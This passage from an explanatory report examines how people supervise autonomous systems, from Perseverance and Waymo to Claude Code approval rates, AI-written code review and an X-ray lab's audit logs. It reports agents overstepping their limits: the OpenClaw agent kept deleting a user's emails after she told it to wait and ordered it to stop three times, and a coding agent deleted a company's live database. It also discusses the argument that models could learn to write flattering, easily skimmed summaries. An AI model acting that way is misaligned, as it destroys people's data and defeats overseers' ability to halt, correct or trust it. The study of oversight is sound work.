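Kaufmann (2022) contrasts the competition's single supervisor with traditional planetary missions, in which a team of operators and scientists controls one rover. In Mars missions, human attention is relatively plentiful and latency is the main difficulty. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. The practical delay is often much longer because rovers send most of their data through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day.

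Engineers usually send a rover instructions for a Martian day or more. People on Earth choose the scientific goals, the destination and the rough route. The rover finds its own way around rocks and stops if it can't find a safe path. Its software can also pick out interesting rocks and point instruments at them before anyone on Earth has seen the pictures.

Mars rovers now make more of their own driving decisions. In 2023, Vandi Verma and colleagues at NASA reported that the Perseverance rover's navigation software had assessed the ground for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. The earlier rover Opportunity covered 2.4 kilometres this way in 14 years, or about 5% of its total distance. Perseverance also drove almost 700 metres without anyone reviewing the route on the way. The distance to Mars had not changed, so latency alone can't explain the difference. Latency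 gives engineers a reason to want autonomy, but how much they can use depends on how well the rover can see and plan.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude used orbital images and height data to choose the waypoints, a job that human planners normally do. It did this on Earth, so the rover itself did not become more autonomous. Engineers tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them.

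According to Anthropic, the engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. They made one change partly because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow stretch. The engineers reviewed the route before sending it, so the communication delay to Mars did not weaken their control over it. Two drives are too few to show whether Claude plans better or safer routes than people do.

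### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has a fast link, but the person at the other end may have to help dozens of cars. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and requests a person's help when something is unclear, such as which lane a row of cones has closed. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says that its software stays in control of the car throughout and doesn't rely only on the person's answer. In February 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per person, far more than any supervisor had in the Subterranean Challenge.

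One person can help many cars only if they rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Reuters and other news organizations reported that Waymo cars had stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

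A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 people look after 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the group can answer 40 questions a minute. If each car drives for an hour between questions, the cars ask about 16 a minute and rarely have to wait. If a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the group can't keep up, and each car gets an answer only every 25 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and spends almost all of the other 15 in the queue, a wait that a faster link would not shorten.

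Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. It also said it would revise the confirmation checks, which it had introduced as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road. In effect, it chose to give the cars more autonomy. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how often the assistants' answers had changed what a car did. If the assistants nearly always told the car to go ahead, the checks mainly caused delay, but if they sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake, Waymo needs another way to prevent such mistakes.

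The statement is Waymo's account of its own failure. Waymo blamed the backlog for the delays, but poor connections may have contributed, because a power cut can also disrupt mobile phone networks.

### Is the link or human attention scarcer?

| Case | People and machines | What ran short |
|---|---|---|
| Subterranean Challenge | One supervisor, several robots | The link and attention, at different moments |
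| Perseverance | A team of people, one rover | Chances to communicate |
| Waymo during the power cut | One person, dozens of cars | Attention, by the company's account |

In a single run, MARBLE's robots came close to six objects that the team never reported. Information about three of them reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice. The other three were in places from which the robots couldn't communicate. Another 15 objects lay in areas that the robots never reached, so better legs, wheels and sensors might have earned more points than a better link or more attention from the supervisor.

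A better link can also strain the supervisor's attention by giving them more to look at. To score six objects that the robots' cameras had identified, MARBLE's supervisor had to sort through 21 reports, ten of them false. MARBLE used only four robots so that its supervisor could keep track of them, which is the limit that fan-out describes. Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues (2024) recall in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* that Team Explorer had people remind the supervisor of tasks, while Team CoSTAR used a software assistant that scheduled work for both the supervisor and the robots.

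While the robots are behind thick walls, the radio limits what the officer at the car park can do, and queued tasks and standing rules help most. Within minutes, all four robots could come back into range at once, each with pictures and questions, and the officer's time would become the limit. The robots should then send their most urgent finding first and keep the rest until the officer asks for it.

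### What the trials leave mixed together

No one in these trials varied the link while keeping everything else the same. Teams in the Subterranean Challenge differed in their robots, radios, software and supervisors, and each had only one final run. Chance also played a large part in the results. Two teams tied for first place, and a tie-break on timing decided the winner. One of MARBLE's robots slipped on a wet-looking rock and fell, which is weak evidence about how the team had divided decisions between people and robots.

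It is also impossible to know what MARBLE would have scored without its two long interventions, because the robots would have spent those 14 minutes exploring somewhere else.

Measurements of the links can mislead. Biggie and colleagues assessed latency by timing the gaps between messages that a robot sent once a second, and found that most arrived within 5% of the expected interval. This shows that the link was steady, but the gaps would have been just as regular if every message had arrived ten seconds late. A supervisor steering a robot through fog would have found a link with that delay almost unusable.

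Robinson and colleagues' design could separate some of these causes with a few changes. The researchers could run half the missions with relays and half without, or add a fixed delay to the operator's commands. They could also alternate which condition comes first and include less experienced operators. Their 12 missions took three days and needed a safety observer to follow every robot, which helps explain why field trials have so few runs.

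## Usage records and incident reports from software agents

Field trials have few runs, but software agents leave records of millions of working sessions. Most of these agents run on ordinary computers, so their messages reach a person almost at once. Communication is limited by the person's attention. A coding agent can produce 500 words in seconds, but someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about two minutes to read them.

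Suppose an agent works for 20 seconds and then asks permission for its next command, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. The agent spends 60% of its time waiting. The fan-out formula gives 20/30 + 1 ≈ 1.7, so the person can't keep even two such agents busy. If the person only glances at each command for two seconds, fan-out rises to 20/2 + 1 = 11. Skimming therefore looks more productive as long as no harmful command comes up.

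The people in these records chose how closely to supervise their agents. Differences between new and experienced users may therefore reflect who kept using the tool as well as what users learned from it.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. The study measures *turns*, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

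Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That length then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Run time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

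| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent never had to wait for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares people with fewer than 50 sessions and people with about 750. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. Part of the rise in interruptions may be less meaningful, because people who have switched approvals off can no longer object by refusing an action and can only interrupt.

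The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so the rate nearly doubled, but 91% of their turns still went uninterrupted. The number of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught, because they also interrupted for other reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the person had enough help to continue alone.

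Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a vague request in 13% and seeking approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The records also don't include questions the agent should have asked but didn't, and tests with incomplete instructions suggest there are many.

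### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the prompts asking permission for a single action. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To measure attention, someone has to insert a command that people ought to refuse.

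Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can explain only part of the result, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Differences between testers may also explain some of the decline. Those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start.

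The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people might do better at work, but they also have more prompts to get through there. Anthropic later reported that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, and the company says users can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from the prompts. Many people respond by turning the prompts off. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point run the agent without permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

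An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked to 943. Human approval may add more when the danger depends on something only the person knows, for example that a database labelled "test" holds the only copy of a customer's data.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing step-by-step approval with the automatic check as the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different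 kinds of work.

### Do people read plans more carefully?

The same users who refused 3% of single actions rejected 39% of plans. A plan contains more to object to, so the difference doesn't establish that people give plans more attention than prompts, or that agents should send more plans.

Suppose people object to 3% of steps, whether they see them in a prompt or in a plan. They would then reject 39% of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading them any more carefully than prompts. Real objections aren't independent of each other, as this calculation assumes, but it shows that length alone could produce a gap of this size.

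People also make different decisions when they review the two kinds of message. With a permission prompt, they decide whether a command may run, while with a plan, they decide whether it is the right way to do the job. Someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and before any work is done they can redirect the agent with one sentence. A high rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans, since participants in controlled studies of plan review accepted many faulty ones.

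The agent learns more from answers to plans. An answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries about 0.19 bits on average, because the agent could usually have guessed it. An answer that is "no" 39% of the time carries about 0.96 bits, five times as much. These figures measure only how hard the answer is to predict, so a person who answered by tossing a coin would supply a full bit without using any judgment.

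A fairer test would randomly assign people to see the same dangerous step in either a plan or a prompt. Until someone runs that test, the better argument for plans is that they let a person decide on many actions with one answer, before any of them happens.

### Code that outruns its reviewers

Programmers also check an agent's work after it submits a *pull request*, a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. The monthly average per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

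The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the number of active developers also grew. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If other pull requests grew in proportion, each reviewer faced roughly three and a half times as much code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and they approved nearly all the extra pull requests without comment.

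He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, so reviewers weren't approving AI's code with less scrutiny than other code.

The study detected no harm from thinner review. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the missing reviews may have been unnecessary. But these measures wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as working code that nobody at the company understands.

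Results elsewhere are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of changes not attributed to AI. The review rate for changes attributed to AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change, which suggests that human attention is spread more thinly well beyond one firm.

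### Rebuilding decisions from the logs

People who can't follow an agent's work as it happens may still be able to find out later who decided what. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Brookhaven National Laboratory in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. One scientist directed a team of agents through three X-ray experiments totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent divided the work among others that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next.

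The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents. An AI model then rebuilt the history, linking each idea to the decision about it, the change in the code and the result. Human annotators and two models from another company checked samples. A chain of events passed only if every link was right, including who got credit for each step. One human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of the sampled chains, and the two models confirmed 79% to 94%.

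People could therefore usually verify a history that a machine had laid out for them. The study didn't test whether they could find it in the raw logs without help. Two people who classified 60 messages by purpose, using simple labels such as "idea" or "decision", agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The method also requires agents to write to each other in words.

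The reconstructed history shows that a person may keep control while saying little. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the decisions on ideas that the team settled in a later message. The scientist's share was 51% to 55% when leaving out ideas that participants decided for themselves. These counts weight every decision equally, so they can't show whether the scientist made the most important ones. They also come from one scientist and one instrument.

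In one case, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres. The scientist then noticed on a live plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. With the plot, the scientist could check the actual result, not just the reported setting, without reading the log.

### The stop orders that stopped nothing

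Logs don't help someone who needs to stop an agent immediately. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she told it to. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue described the incident in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog with her screenshot of the conversation.

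The arrangement had worked well on a small practice inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier conversation because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction removed her instruction to wait.

| Message | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Yue's instruction to wait for approval | Arrived, but was gone after compaction |
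| A request for approval before deleting | The agent never sent one |
| A question and three orders to stop, sent from her phone between 6:00 and 6:03 PM | Appeared in the chat, but the deletions went on |

Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

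Nothing forced the agent to deal with Yue's stop orders before its next action. It isn't clear from the screenshot whether the software held the orders back until the agent finished its current work, or whether the model received them and carried on. Yue could see the agent's commands scrolling past on her phone, and the word "stop" takes only a few bits to send, so neither a lack of information nor limited bandwidth was the problem.

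A separate program could have enforced the order by halting the agent as soon as the order arrived, without leaving the choice to the model. Compaction wouldn't have affected the rule about waiting if the rule had been a permission setting that blocked deletions. The officer's ban on the east stairs needs the same protection, because a robot may lose the ban during a long search if it exists only as a sentence early in the robot's conversation.

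The failure arose from the size of the inbox, so a successful trial on a small task is weak evidence about how an agent will handle a large one. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such failures happen.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build agents wears down the people who supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). As agents do more of the work, people practise it less, lose track of what is happening and become less able to judge the agents' work. This decline could then reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the models will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

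The usage records support parts of this argument. The testers who blocked fewer commands later in a session may have been tired, and the reviewers who approved more changes without comment had twice as many to check. Neither result shows that anyone had lost a skill. The paper's evidence for that comes mainly from research into other uses of automation and from developers' own reports. These causes need different remedies. A break helps a tired reviewer but doesn't shorten a queue that has doubled, and only regular practice without the agent will preserve a skill. The paper doesn't test its prediction of a training loop.

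Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as the work goes on. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and experienced Claude Code users do seem to have changed how they supervise.

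Anthropic, by contrast, concludes from its records that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. On this view, people should supervise plans and exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They propose limits on what an agent may do without asking, and reviews that cover a batch of related changes at once. But they cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Yue's agent departed from a clear instruction, so approving a plan is of limited use unless something checks that the agent follows it.

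Supervising only the exceptions would take much less attention. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that requested approval only for these would make about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. However, a model classified the actions, and an agent that fails to identify an irreversible action won't request approval for it. A person also has to read each request, and most testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. In simulation, approval gates worked best when the team had chosen them itself and kept a shared record of what each task needed.

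Another remedy is to make fewer actions irreversible. The founder of a car-rental software company told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds in April 2026. No one could have read a prompt and intervened in that time. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the hosting company gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. The hosting company recovered the data and now allows 48 hours in both cases. With this delay, the agent can still work quickly, and a person has two days to reverse a deletion.

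Whichever arrangement a team chooses, it can't tell from its approval rate whether reviewers are checking what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The officer's team could do this in training by having a robot ask for permission to take the east stairs during a long run of routine requests.
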